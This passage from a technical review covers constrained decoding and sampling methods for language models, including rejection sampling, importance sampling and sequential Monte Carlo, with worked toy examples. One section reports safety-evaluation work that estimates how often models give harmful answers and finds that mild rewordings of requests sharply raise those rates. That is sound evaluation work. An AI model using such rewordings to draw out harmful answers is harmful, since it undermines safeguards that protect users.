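Park and colleagues introduced a method that does so, called adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures, or ASAp. For every unfinished text, ASAp keeps an upper bound, initially 1, on the lookahead probability. It blocks forbidden tokens as masking does, multiplies each remaining token's probability by the bound for the text that token would create, and draws the next token in proportion to the results. After finishing a text, it works backwards, lowering the bound at each point to the sum, over the permitted next tokens, of each token's probability times the bound that follows it. Every text ASAp produces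 is valid, and they prove that the bounds converge to the true lookahead probabilities.

However, the early samples can be worse than those from plain masking. Suppose the first text from the toy model is Az. The bound after A falls to the correct 0.05, but the bound after B is still 1. The next text is then Az with probability 0.03/(0.03 + 0.40) = 0.07, far below the correct 0.273. If the first text is Bz instead, the next one is Az with probability 0.60/(0.60 + 0.08) = 0.88. ASAp oversamples openings it hasn't explored because their bounds are still too high, and a real grammar has an enormous number of openings to explore.

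Park and colleagues drew 2,000 texts from Mistral-7B for each of 36 tasks and compared the averages with those of the target. ASAp cut the sum of squared errors from 2.259 to 1.242 on tasks about writing string-handling programs and from 1.852 to 0.802 on tasks about binary arithmetic, but on six sentence-parsing tasks the error rose from 0.109 to 0.159. Park and colleagues name slow convergence as the main limitation, and on some tasks 2,000 texts brought hardly any improvement. Özgü and colleagues allowed 100 texts per grammar, and ASAp was further from the target than plain masking on 11 of 14 grammars.

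The method in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (CARS) stores the same kind of information but remains exact. It draws from the model with all known dead ends removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. It doesn't block any other tokens, so draws can still fail, and CARS discards those that do.

Suppose the first draw from the toy model is Aw, which fails. CARS checks every token along the way and removes Aw, Ax and Ay, which together have a probability of 0.57, leaving 0.43. The next draw therefore starts with A with probability 0.03/0.43 = 0.07, the same as in ASAp. After B, ASAp would force z, while CARS lets the model write w 80% of the time and then rejects the text. The chances of drawing Az and Bz therefore stay in the ratio 3 to 8, so accepted texts follow the target distribution exactly. Removing the three texts also raises the acceptance rate from 0.11 to 0.11/0.43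 = 0.26, and once CARS has explored B as well, every draw succeeds. Counting from the first draw, CARS needs 2.6 draws on average to produce a valid text, compared with 9.1 for plain rejection sampling.

Removing a dead end never changes the relative probabilities of the permitted texts, so CARS is exact from the first sample on. Successive samples are independent, and the program can stop updating its records at any time without introducing bias.

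After a failed draw, CARS removes every dead end next to the path it took, while simpler forms of adaptive rejection remove only the one they hit. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that removing errors one at a time helps little when there are very many, because the program must discover each one. In one example from the CARS paper, which uses a grammar for sums such as 1+0+1, a single failed draw of "0++" lets CARS rule out 63% of the model's probability. Removing only the failed opening would rule out 9%.

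The table shows the average number of draws per valid text in three of the paper's experiments. For molecules, only different molecules count.

| Task | Plain rejection | Removing only the failed opening | CARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| XML files | more than 20 | more than 20 | 4.4 |
| Descriptions of molecules | 7.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Database queries | 2.06 | 1.39 | 1.11 |

Failed draws do little to improve CARS when a text can break the constraint in many unrelated ways. If the constraint requires a particular twentieth token, for example, each failed draw rules out only texts that begin with the same nineteen tokens. On one set of database test files, none of the exact methods produced 100 valid files from the Qwen models within 2,000 attempts.

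The experiments also suggest that exact samples can be more useful than masked ones. Database queries from the exact methods gave the right answer 57% to 58% of the time, compared with 52.5% for masking. All four exact methods scored about the same, as expected from methods that sample from the same distribution. XML files from CARS exercised 7,985 lines of the program under test, compared with 7,115 for files from masking. But staying faithful to the model helps only if the model is good at the task. In Park and colleagues' tests, ASAp produced correct solutions 38% more often than masking on binary arithmetic but 73% less often on string-handling programs.

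### Predicting the lookahead probability from the parser

ASAp and CARS start from scratch with every new prompt. SHIM, a method by Özgü and colleagues, instead trains a small statistical model once for each grammar to predict the lookahead probability, and uses its predictions for every later text.

Masking programs already contain a parser, which tracks where the text stands in the grammar, and a lexer, which tracks partly written words. If the text so far is "(bv" in one grammar, the lexer's state shows that the word can only become "bvand", "bvlshr" or "bvor". SHIM uses the two states and a candidate next token to predict whether the finished text will be valid. To train it, the researchers had the language model write 1,000 texts without constraints and labelled each one valid or invalid. They then fitted a logistic regression or a small neural network to predict the label from the states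 and tokens at each step. During generation, the program multiplies the probability of each permitted token by this prediction.

This is an approximation, because two unfinished texts can have the same parser and lexer states but very different chances of ending in a valid text. But on 14 grammars for binary arithmetic with Mistral-7B, the logistic regression took only 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. The researchers think it was faster than masking because it avoids the long detours that masking can force. On a full grammar for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single text.

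The logistic regression also came closer to the target than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities and is 0 if they are identical. Both versions of SHIM that used the parser and lexer reduced the divergence by a factor of 4 to 5 on average. The researchers tested only four database query cases, and the logistic regression did better than masking on three of them.

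These comparisons cover only part of the distribution. The researchers drew 1,000 texts from the model, kept the valid ones, and rescaled each method's probabilities over that set. Texts outside the set didn't count, even if masking produced them often. In the Mixtral example, 00000 is so improbable under the model that it would almost certainly be missing from the set, so the comparison would leave out masking's worst error.

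SHIM also needs enough valid texts to learn from. At an acceptance rate of 0.004, a training set of 1,000 texts would contain about four valid ones. It is therefore best suited to grammars that the model already follows fairly often and that many requests will share.

### Rejecting single tokens

A program can also use rejection within a single step instead of masking. Masking requires checking every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000. For grammars, software can do most of these checks in advance. If the constraint is an arbitrary program, such as a simulation that tests a plan, checking every token can take far longer than running the language model.

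*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that draws a token from the model and checks only that token. If the token is forbidden, the method removes it, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws again. The accepted token has exactly the same distribution as under masking. On a task of matching complicated text patterns, the method typically checked two or three tokens per step and was about 50 times faster than masking, taking 0.13 seconds per text instead of 6.91.

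The token is an exact sample from the masked distribution, so whole texts have the same distortion as with masking. Correcting the distortion requires the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step. The product of these totals is the ratio s(x)/q(x), which is 0.05 for Az and 0.20 for Bz. Masking computes the totals anyway, but a program that has checked only three tokens doesn't have them.

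Lipkin and colleagues found an unbiased way to estimate each total. After finding a permitted token, the program keeps it as the output but goes on drawing until it finds a permitted token again, which may be the same one. If it rejected n tokens altogether, and the ones it rejected before the first success had a total probability of ψ, the estimate is

$$\frac{1-\psi}{n+1}.$$

After B in the toy model, the permitted tokens have a total probability of 0.20. The program draws z twice in a row with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the estimate is 1. It draws z, then w, then z with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the estimate is 0.5. With probability 0.8 it draws w first, which leaves only z, and the estimate is (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1. The average is 0.04 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20, which equals the true total even though none of the individual estimates does. Particle methods can use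 such estimates as weights to correct the distribution over whole texts.

Speculative decoding uses rejection to make generation faster. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model computes its own probabilities for them in one pass. The program accepts each drafted token with probability p/q, or with certainty if p is greater than q, where p is the large model's probability and q is the small model's. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement in proportion to p − q among the tokens where p is greater, and drops the rest of the draft. Suppose the small model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, while the large model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The program accepts a drafted A three quarters of the time, which gives A its correct 0.6. It always accepts a drafted B and always replaces a rejected A with B, so B comes up with probability 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Because the program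 replaces rejected tokens, it needs no bound M and never has to restart a text. The output follows the large model's distribution exactly, but if the program masks forbidden tokens in both models, the output follows the large model's masked distribution, which is still distorted. Nie and colleagues show that the acceptance test can use probabilities weighted by lookahead instead. On four small sets of JSON strings, where they could calculate the lookahead probabilities exactly, the samples came within a total variation distance of 0.0052 of the target.

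## Importance sampling: drawing from another distribution and reweighting

Importance sampling corrects for the difference between the proposal and target distributions by weighting every text drawn from the proposal, whereas rejection sampling discards some of them. A text that is twice as likely under the proposal as under the target counts as half a text. The method is mainly used to estimate numbers, such as the probability of a rare answer, but the weights can also be used to select approximate samples from the target.

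### The estimator and its conditions

Suppose we want θ, the average of a function f over the output distribution p, and the program draws N texts from a proposal q. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, f(x_i).$$

The ratio p/q is the importance weight. On average each term contributes

$$\sum_{x:\,q(x)>0} q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) \;=\; \sum_{x:\,q(x)>0} p(x)\, f(x),$$

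because q cancels. This equals θ as long as the proposal can produce every text for which p(x)f(x) is not zero. Texts with f = 0 don't matter, so a proposal for estimating how often a model gives harmful answers never has to write a harmless one.

The program must also compute both probabilities for every text it draws. This is easy with two versions of a downloaded model, since each can score a finished text in one pass. If they share a tokenizer, the program can compute the importance weights from token sequences, without adding up the probabilities of every way to tokenize a string. Text from a commercial interface that reports no token probabilities cannot be reweighted, because q is unknown.

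Token masking makes a convenient proposal. For "ends in z", the weights are the ratios already worked out for rejection sampling, 0.05 for Az and 0.20 for Bz. Masking writes Az with probability 0.6 and Bz with probability 0.4, so the average weight is

$$0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.20 = 0.11,$$

which is Z. The weights cost nothing extra to compute, because masking already produces the totals that go into them.

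The variance is about 18 times lower than that of counting successes, as it was for averaging over hidden reasoning, where the numbers were the same. A hundred masked draws estimate Z with a standard error of 0.007, compared with 0.031 for a hundred ordinary ones. Masking can never have a higher variance than counting here, because its weights lie between 0 and 1. Any quantity in that range with mean Z has a variance of at most Z(1 − Z), which is the variance of counting.

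### Dividing by the total weight

Averages over the target distribution are harder. To estimate what share of the texts ending in z start with A, the exact weights would be p(x | C)/q(x), and computing those requires Z. The self-normalised estimator avoids this by dividing by the total weight:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, f(x_i)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Any constant factor in the weights cancels, so 0.05 and 0.20 can serve as the weights. But a ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased. With one masked draw the weight itself cancels, and the average estimate is 0.6, as if there were no weights. The average falls to 0.456 with two draws, 0.303 with ten and 0.275 with a hundred, close to the correct value of 0.273. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, note that with N draws this bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/N, faster than the random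 error, but can be far from negligible in small samples.

The self-normalised form also has a stricter coverage condition. The proposal must be able to produce every text that the target can produce, even where f is zero (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*). Suppose someone uses masked draws to estimate how often the unconstrained model ends a text in z. The unbiased form gives 0.11 on average. The self-normalised form always gives 1, because every masked draw ends in z and the texts with other endings, which should lower the average, never appear.

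Self-normalised importance sampling has a further limit for rare events. According to Owen, even with the best possible proposal, which puts half its draws inside the event, the variance can't approach zero. The relative error with N draws stays above roughly 2/√N, so an error of 10% takes at least about 400 draws. Direct counting needs far more for the same error, 100/p draws for an event of small probability p.

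Weights can also turn a pool of proposed texts into approximate samples. The program draws N texts and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. In the toy model, this picks Az with probability 0.456 from a pool of two masked draws and 0.303 from a pool of ten. These figures match the earlier ones because the probability of picking Az is the average of the self-normalised estimate. Several picks from the same pool are not independent, and a text with a large weight may be picked repeatedly. Sequential Monte Carlo makes such picks among unfinished texts during generation.

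### DISC: rejection first, resampling as a fallback

*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes DISC, a method that combines weights with rejection to choose an answer from a fixed list of permitted texts. DISC draws a text with masking and accepts it with probability equal to its weight. If it rejects K texts in a row, it draws K new ones and picks one in proportion to the weights.

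The first stage is rejection sampling from a masked proposal with M = 1, so in the toy model the accepted texts are exact samples, but only 11% of draws pass. The user still always gets a permitted text after at most 2K draws. With K = 4, the program accepts one of its first four draws 37% of the time and otherwise uses the fallback. Overall, it returns Az with probability 0.327, compared with 0.6 under masking.

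Ye and colleagues prove that the divergence from the target shrinks exponentially as K grows. The rate depends on Z, because the program uses the fallback with probability (1 − Z)ᴷ. If Z were 0.004, as it seemed to be for the SQLite files, a program with K = 4 would use the fallback 98% of the time.

The method was tested on tasks where the model must name the right Wikipedia page or database entry out of about five million. Scores range from 0 to 1.

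| Task | Masking | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a name in an article, first model | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| Identifying a name in an article, second model | 0.776 | 0.776 | 0.785 | 0.789 |
| Finding documents | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.637 | 0.640 |
| Finding database entries | 0.600 | 0.640 | 0.683 | 0.735 |
| Finding evidence about climate claims | 0.271 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.295 |

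By their account, K = 1 should perform the same as masking, so the 0.04 gap on database entries is probably mostly noise. But the gains from K = 2 are consistent.

However, higher accuracy isn't evidence of faithful sampling, because these tasks reward one best answer and anything that steers the program towards probable titles will help. For the second name-identification model, a beam search of width 2 raised the average score from 0.776 to 0.807 with no increase in K, which was a bigger gain than K = 4 achieved. In these tests, the program also checked only the 50 most probable tokens at each step. A title that needs a token outside those 50 can never appear, whatever the value of K, so the proposal breaks the coverage condition. Checking 1,000 tokens hardly changed the scores, but a few missing rare titles would not show up in accuracy scores.

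DISC was also sometimes faster than masking. On database entries, it took 77 seconds with K = 4, while masking took 172 seconds. It was faster because it looks up permitted tokens more quickly on the GPU. With K = 1, the same software took 20 seconds.

### How many draws the sample is worth

Unequal weights waste draws. If the weights were fixed numbers and the values f(xᵢ) independent with equal variance, the weighted average would have the same variance as an ordinary average of

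$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

draws. This is the effective sample size. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, a 2025 textbook, expresses it as N times the squared mean of the weights divided by the mean of their squares. For masking in the toy model, that is 0.11²/0.0175 = 0.69, so a thousand masked draws are worth about 690 from the target. Rejection sampling from the same proposal keeps 550 of them, and it has to know the bound M, which weighting doesn't need.

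The formula is only a rule of thumb, because real weights depend on the texts. Elvira and colleagues object that it ignores f and can never exceed N, even though a good proposal can beat direct draws from the target. In the toy model, for example, a large masked sample estimates the share of Az as accurately as a direct sample 21% larger, because masking produces a more even mix of the two texts than the target does.

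For rare events, the effective sample size can greatly understate an estimate's accuracy. Owen estimated the chance that a software project with ten tasks would take more than 70 days, using a proposal that lengthened the four most critical tasks. The effective sample size was only 7,470 out of 200,000 draws, yet the variance was about 1,200 times lower than that of direct counting. The effective sample size can also greatly overstate accuracy. After resampling, all weights are equal, so it equals the full N even if every text in the sample is a copy of the same one.

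### The ideal proposal, and why length makes it necessary

The variance of the unbiased estimator is lowest when the proposal is proportional to p(x)|f(x)|. If f is never negative, every draw then gives the same value and the variance is zero. For "ends in z", this proposal is the target. Both weights are then 0.11, so one draw is enough to find Z. But building this proposal requires Z and all the lookahead probabilities, which importance sampling was meant to avoid computing. In practice, people look for a proposal close to the ideal one.

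It has to be very close for long texts, because the weight of a text is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose these ratios are independent, with a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1.05, so that each is typically off by about 22%. For a text of n tokens the mean squared weight is 1.05ⁿ, and the effective share of the sample is its inverse:

$$1.05^{-100} \approx 0.0076.$$

A thousand weighted texts of 100 tokens are equivalent to fewer than eight independent draws from the target distribution. At 500 tokens, it would take about 39 billion texts to match a single independent draw. For the effective sample size to be half the number of texts at that length, the mean squared weight per token would have to be 1.0014.

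That calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because a few extreme weights dominate the mean square. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, when the logarithms of the weights stay near their average, the number of draws needed is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages those logarithms over the target. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that taking logarithms dampens the extreme weights, and that the divergence can be finite even when the mean squared error is infinite. If the log-weights in the example follow a bell curve, the number of draws needed at 500 tokens is about 200,000 instead of 39 billion.

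The threshold is only a guide to scale. Owen calculates that using the theorem to guarantee 95% confidence would require 6.55 × 10¹² times the threshold.

For a rare event, the relevant divergence is between the target, restricted to that event, and the proposal. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates and refines this condition. With the unaltered toy model as the proposal, the condition gives a threshold of 1/Z, or 9.1 draws, the same as for rejection sampling. Masking lowers the threshold to 1.2 draws.

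### Weights that nobody has seen

Importance sampling can fail without visible signs. For example, a proposal for "ends in z" might produce Az with probability 0.999 and Bz with probability 0.001. It covers both texts, so the estimator is unbiased, but the weight is 0.03 for Az and 80 for Bz.

In 90% of samples of a hundred draws, Bz never appears. All hundred weights are then equal, so the measured variance is zero and the effective sample size is 100 out of 100, but the estimate of Z is 0.03 and the true value is 0.11. In the other 10% of samples, the estimate is at least 0.83. The estimate is correct on average, but a single run will probably give an answer almost four times too low, with no sign of the error in the measured variance or effective sample size.

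Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the problem is general. People often stop sampling when the variance estimated from the sample falls below a tolerance. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this test will, with high probability, pass by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, however hard the problem is. They suggest instead checking the heaviest draw's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated runs. This catches many bad proposals. In Owen's first attempt at the software project, for example, he stretched all ten tasks, and one draw out of 10,000 held 43% of the weight. But Chatterjee and Diaconis also give a case, much like the toy example, where their test passes long before the estimate is accurate, because nearly all weights are equal and one rare text carries half the target probability.

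It is safer to limit the weights in advance. If the program draws a fraction α of its texts from the original model and the rest from the proposal, no weight can exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, the weight of Bz in the bad example falls from 80 to 9, and Bz appears in 59% of samples of a hundred draws. The drawback is that a tenth of the draws come from the original model, which rarely produces the event.

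### Rare inputs in small models

An early application to language models reweighted inputs instead of outputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random token sequence would lead a tiny model to output a particular token. The models had one, two or four layers and always chose the most likely next token. The true probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each method could call the model about 65,000 times, so direct sampling would usually find no instances of the token. To check the estimates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, enough to expect only about four instances at the lowest probability.

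One of the importance samplers raised the probability of input tokens that push the model towards the chosen output, treating each position separately. The other changed one token at a time and could find combinations of tokens that work together. Both were compared with activation extrapolation, which doesn't search for inputs that produce the output. It runs the model on ordinary random inputs, fits a distribution to the model's internal state or output scores, and estimates the rare probability from the tail. The best version split the internal state into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, producing 4.3 billion artificial states from 65,000 runs.

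The researchers scored each method by a loss that is 0 for a perfect estimate and 1.4 for one that is ten times too high. On the four-layer model, the average loss was 1.48 for the importance sampler that changed tokens one at a time, 1.92 for the other importance sampler, 2.16 for the best extrapolation method and 2.62 for always giving the same constant. Importance sampling did best, but none of these methods was accurate. The raw methods, which often returned zero, were also worse than these scores suggest, because before scoring the researchers adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens.

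Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling can only estimate an output's probability from sampled inputs that produce it. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, so an importance sampler would return zero, but the probability is easy to calculate if the hash is treated as random.

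### Harmful answers in larger models

Angell and colleagues instead fix the request and estimate the probability of a harmful answer, using five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The gap they found for Llama-3.1-8B between one greedy answer and 10,000 random draws appeared in all five. The table shows the share of the 313 requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 draws |
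|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Each model has 10,000 chances to fail in the second column, compared with one in the first. If the probability of a harmful answer were exactly 1 in 10,000 for every request, the second column would show 63%. The figures don't measure how often users would see harm. They also depend heavily on the number of draws. For example, the larger Llama model looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples but less safe after 1,000 draws.

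They also depend on the judge, a language model that scored each answer from 0 to 1, with scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. One answer that scored exactly 0.75 warned that the activity was illegal and then offered general steps, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it was harmful. A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would be excellent by ordinary standards, but it would still have a 63% chance of flagging at least one answer in a set of 10,000 harmless ones. When harmful answers are this rare, someone has to read the flagged ones.

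To estimate the probabilities with fewer draws, the researchers altered copies of each model to make harmful answers more likely, then reweighted the answers using the original model's probabilities. To keep the sampling close to the original, they either blended the copy's next-token probabilities with the original's or had the copy write only the opening and the original finish. Blending at every token guarantees coverage, but each token can multiply the weight by up to 1/α, where α is the original's share of the blend, so the cap on the weight grows exponentially with length. Letting the original finish handles length better, because every token it writes multiplies the weight by exactly 1.

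The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct draws but used 10 to 20 times fewer draws. Five hundred were enough to estimate probabilities around 0.0001. That count excludes the extra draws used to choose the copy, which were made on a tenth of the requests.

The comparison also left out every request for which the 10,000 direct draws contained no harmful answer. Harmful answers are rarest for these requests, so the method would be most useful there. Some of the estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², but 10,000 draws without a harmful answer can only rule out probabilities above about 0.0003. A copy that misses one common kind of harmful answer would give an estimate that is stable but too low.

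Weighting can magnify a single error by the judge. Suppose the original refuses 99.9% of the time and the copy 10%. A refusal then has an average weight of about 10, and a harmful answer about 0.001. One refusal wrongly flagged as harmful counts as much as about 9,000 harmful answers. With 500 draws and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, such an error would occur in only about 0.5% of runs, but it would make the estimate about 20 times too high.

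Because each estimate takes only a few hundred draws, the researchers could measure how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. Rewording one request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 0.19. Picking the worst of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such jumps, but direct sampling confirmed the pattern. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 draws to 11% of the originals and 61% of the worst rewordings.

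They then used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results. The random split put different wordings of the same request in both groups, so the test shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but not how well it would do on new kinds of request.

The method requires access to the model's weights. The experiments covered only single replies without reasoning, but Angell and colleagues show that the method extends to reasoning models if the importance weight includes the hidden reasoning as well as the answer. With thousands of reasoning tokens, though, the copy would have to stay extremely close to the original, or the original would have to take over generation early.

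## Sequential Monte Carlo and weighted ensembles: reallocating effort among unfinished texts

Importance sampling weights each text only after generating all of it, and for long texts most of that work is wasted. Sequential Monte Carlo generates several texts in parallel and checks their weights along the way, dropping texts with low weights and copying those with high weights. Weighted ensembles similarly shift computation among unfinished texts to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs, but they draw every token from the original model.

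### Extending, weighting and resampling

Statisticians call the unfinished texts particles. The program extends each of K particles by one token drawn from a proposal q, then gives the particle a weight. It then resamples by drawing K new particles from the old ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. This tends to make several copies of heavy particles and drop light ones. The program repeats these steps until every text is finished.

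Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, write the weight at step t as

$$w_t = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \cdot \frac{\psi(x_{\le t})}{\psi(x_{<t})},$$

where ψ is an estimate of the lookahead probability. The first factor corrects for the proposal, as in importance sampling. The second is above 1 if the new token has improved the text's prospects and below 1 if it has made them worse. For the empty text ψ can be 1. For a finished text, the program replaces ψ with the constraint itself, which is 1 or 0.

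Suppose we want texts that end in z, and the program has drawn the first tokens A, A, B and B from the toy model. With exact lookahead probabilities, the weights are 0.05, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.20. They add up to 0.50, so each new particle is a copy of a given A with probability 0.1 and of a given B with probability 0.4. Masking then forces every text to end in z. The weight at this step is 1 for every particle, because the lookahead probability already accounts for how unlikely z was.

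To estimate Z, the program multiplies the average weights of all the steps:

$$\hat Z = \prod_t \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_t^{(k)}.$$

In the example this is 0.125 × 1 = 0.125, while the true value is 0.11.

### An unbiased estimate from approximate texts

The estimate is too high because half of the four first tokens happened to be B, which the model generates only 40% of the time. A run with four particles gives 0.05, 0.0875, 0.125, 0.1625 or 0.20, depending on how many of the first tokens are B. None of these is correct, but the estimates average exactly 0.11 over repeated runs.

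Resampling preserves this average. In a set of K particles with total weight W, a particle of weight w gets Kw/W copies on average. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, reset every copy to the set's average weight, W/K, so the particle's copies have a total weight of w on average.

Zhao and colleagues show that the estimate of Z stays unbiased even if the lookahead estimates are poor. Suppose the program swapped them, using 0.20 for A and 0.05 for B. It would mostly copy A, but the last step would weight each A by 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 and each B by 0.20/0.05 = 4. Starting from A, A, B and B, the estimate of Z would still average 0.125. Individual runs would be much less accurate, though. In 41% of them, no B would survive and the estimate would be 0.031.

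The only error that causes bias is a lookahead estimate of zero for a text that could still succeed. If the estimated chance of A leading to z were zero, the program would drop every A, and its estimate of Z would average 0.08. Xefteri and colleagues prevent this by allowing a weight of zero only when no continuation can satisfy the target.

The returned texts follow the target distribution only approximately. If the program picks one of its four finished texts at random, the result is Az with probability 0.359, compared with 0.273 under the target and 0.6 under plain masking. As in self-normalised importance sampling, the bias comes from dividing by a total weight that varies from run to run, and it shrinks as the number of particles grows. In the terms of *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), the returned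 texts are consistent and the estimate of Z is unbiased.

Sequential Monte Carlo has no advantage in an example this short, since picking from four weighted masked draws would also give Az with probability 0.359. It helps with longer texts, where most of each copy's tokens are still unwritten.

The estimate of Z can also help show how closely the returned texts follow the target. The logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average, and Lew and colleagues explain that this gap is an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the returned texts and the target. With four particles in the toy model, the gap is 0.062 and the actual divergence is 0.018. The true Z is usually unknown, so the gap is too. Zhao and colleagues therefore add an upper bound on the logarithm of Z, which requires one exact sample from the target. The program runs again with that sample among the particles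 and keeps it through every resampling. If the two bounds are close together, the returned texts are close to exact samples. But getting the exact sample for the upper bound can take hundreds of thousands of draws when the target is a rare event.

### Copies and lost variety

Resampling the particles A, A, B and B keeps only 2.4 of the four on average. Some particles disappear by chance even when all the weights are equal. If a program with ten equally weighted particles resamples after every token, all ten descend from the same particle after fewer than 20 tokens on average. The finished texts then share an opening, so they give almost no information about how the target's texts begin.

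A common remedy is to resample only when the effective sample size falls below a set fraction of K. The four particles in the example have an effective sample size of 2.9, so with a threshold of one half, the program would keep them and their unequal weights without resampling. Xefteri and colleagues used a threshold of one quarter.

Lew and colleagues avoid copies. Their program draws several next tokens for each particle, then cuts the resulting set of candidates back to size without picking any candidate twice. Suppose it had to cut the four candidates in the example to three. It would keep both Bs, choose one of the As by a coin toss, and double that A's weight to 0.10. The total weight would still be 0.50, so the estimate of Z would remain unbiased. The program also stores the network's results for openings that several particles share, and Lew and colleagues estimate that it needs about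 as much computation as beam search.

### Correcting masked texts in hindsight

Token masking is a common proposal. Lew and colleagues show how it can fail by prompting a LLaMA model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. With masking, the model produced fragments such as "mortg" and "infl", which didn't yet break the rule but were hard to continue without breaking it. Sequential Monte Carlo multiplies each particle's weight by the total probability of the permitted tokens at every step. A particle ending in "mortg" therefore loses most of its weight at the next token, because the model gives little probability to any permitted continuation.

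This correction comes only after the mistake. In the toy model, masking permits both A and B, so without a lookahead estimate every weight is still 1 after the first token. The weights differ only once the texts are finished.

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) adds tests that are too slow to run on every possible next token, such as running unfinished code on an example. The program uses fast grammar checks for masking and runs the slow tests only on the current particles. It can run the slow tests at irregular intervals, which is useful because a test must never fail a text that later tokens could repair, and code that stops partway through a line seldom runs.

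The method was tested on Python data analysis, database queries, goal inference and molecule design. Small open models using it did better than models more than eight times larger. The method also did better than those that apply the constraints only at the end, with 5 to 10 times fewer particles. Correcting the weights, running the slow tests and resampling each improved the results. The most accurate methods were also the closest to the target distribution, which suggests that the improvement came from better sampling and not just extra computation.

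The target can also combine several models or prompts. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, wanted GPT-2 to name physicists who are also authors, so they multiplied its probabilities after "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying and rescaling the probabilities at each token favoured bland continuations such as "a great guy", which start with tokens that suit both prompts. Multiplying the probabilities of whole texts favoured "Carl Sagan". Across 200 completions, the whole-text scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the model's probabilities after a prompt that asked directly for a physicist and author, compared with 0.090 for the token-by-token scores. Token-by-token multiplication differs from whole-text multiplication in the same way that masking differs from the true target, and sequential Monte Carlo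 corrects both in the same way.

### Learning to look ahead

A good lookahead estimate lets the program drop a particle before it gets stuck. Zhao and colleagues call such estimates twist functions and train a neural network to produce them. Training raises the estimate for openings of texts drawn from the target and lowers it for openings that the current estimates favour, until the two sets of openings look alike.

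They tested this on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, aiming to sample stories that a classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Ordinary importance sampling from the model generally found none. Resampling with the learned estimates gave nearly exact samples, but only with many particles. When the proposal also used the estimates to choose tokens, the number of particles needed fell by orders of magnitude, and resampling no longer made a difference. If the estimates were exact, this proposal would be ideal for importance sampling because every text would get the same weight.

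How well this works depends on the task. By the rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis, the number of draws needed is roughly the exponential of the divergence between target and proposal. For a milder version of the toxic-story task, the divergence was 1.07, which means about 3 draws. For a harder task, writing 15 tokens that led naturally to 10 given ones, it was 8.87, or about 7,000 draws. Training a proposal directly on exact samples reduced that divergence to 4.90, or about 130 draws.

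In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) calculate the lookahead probability for a simpler model instead of learning it for each constraint. They write the constraint as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads tokens and accepts the text if it ends in a permitted state. By working backwards from the token limit, a program can tell which states still leave enough room to finish. Ordinary masking doesn't check this, so the model can keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens. With 16 particles, ordinary masking produced valid function calls in JSON 95.4% of the time, compared with 100% for the automaton-based method.

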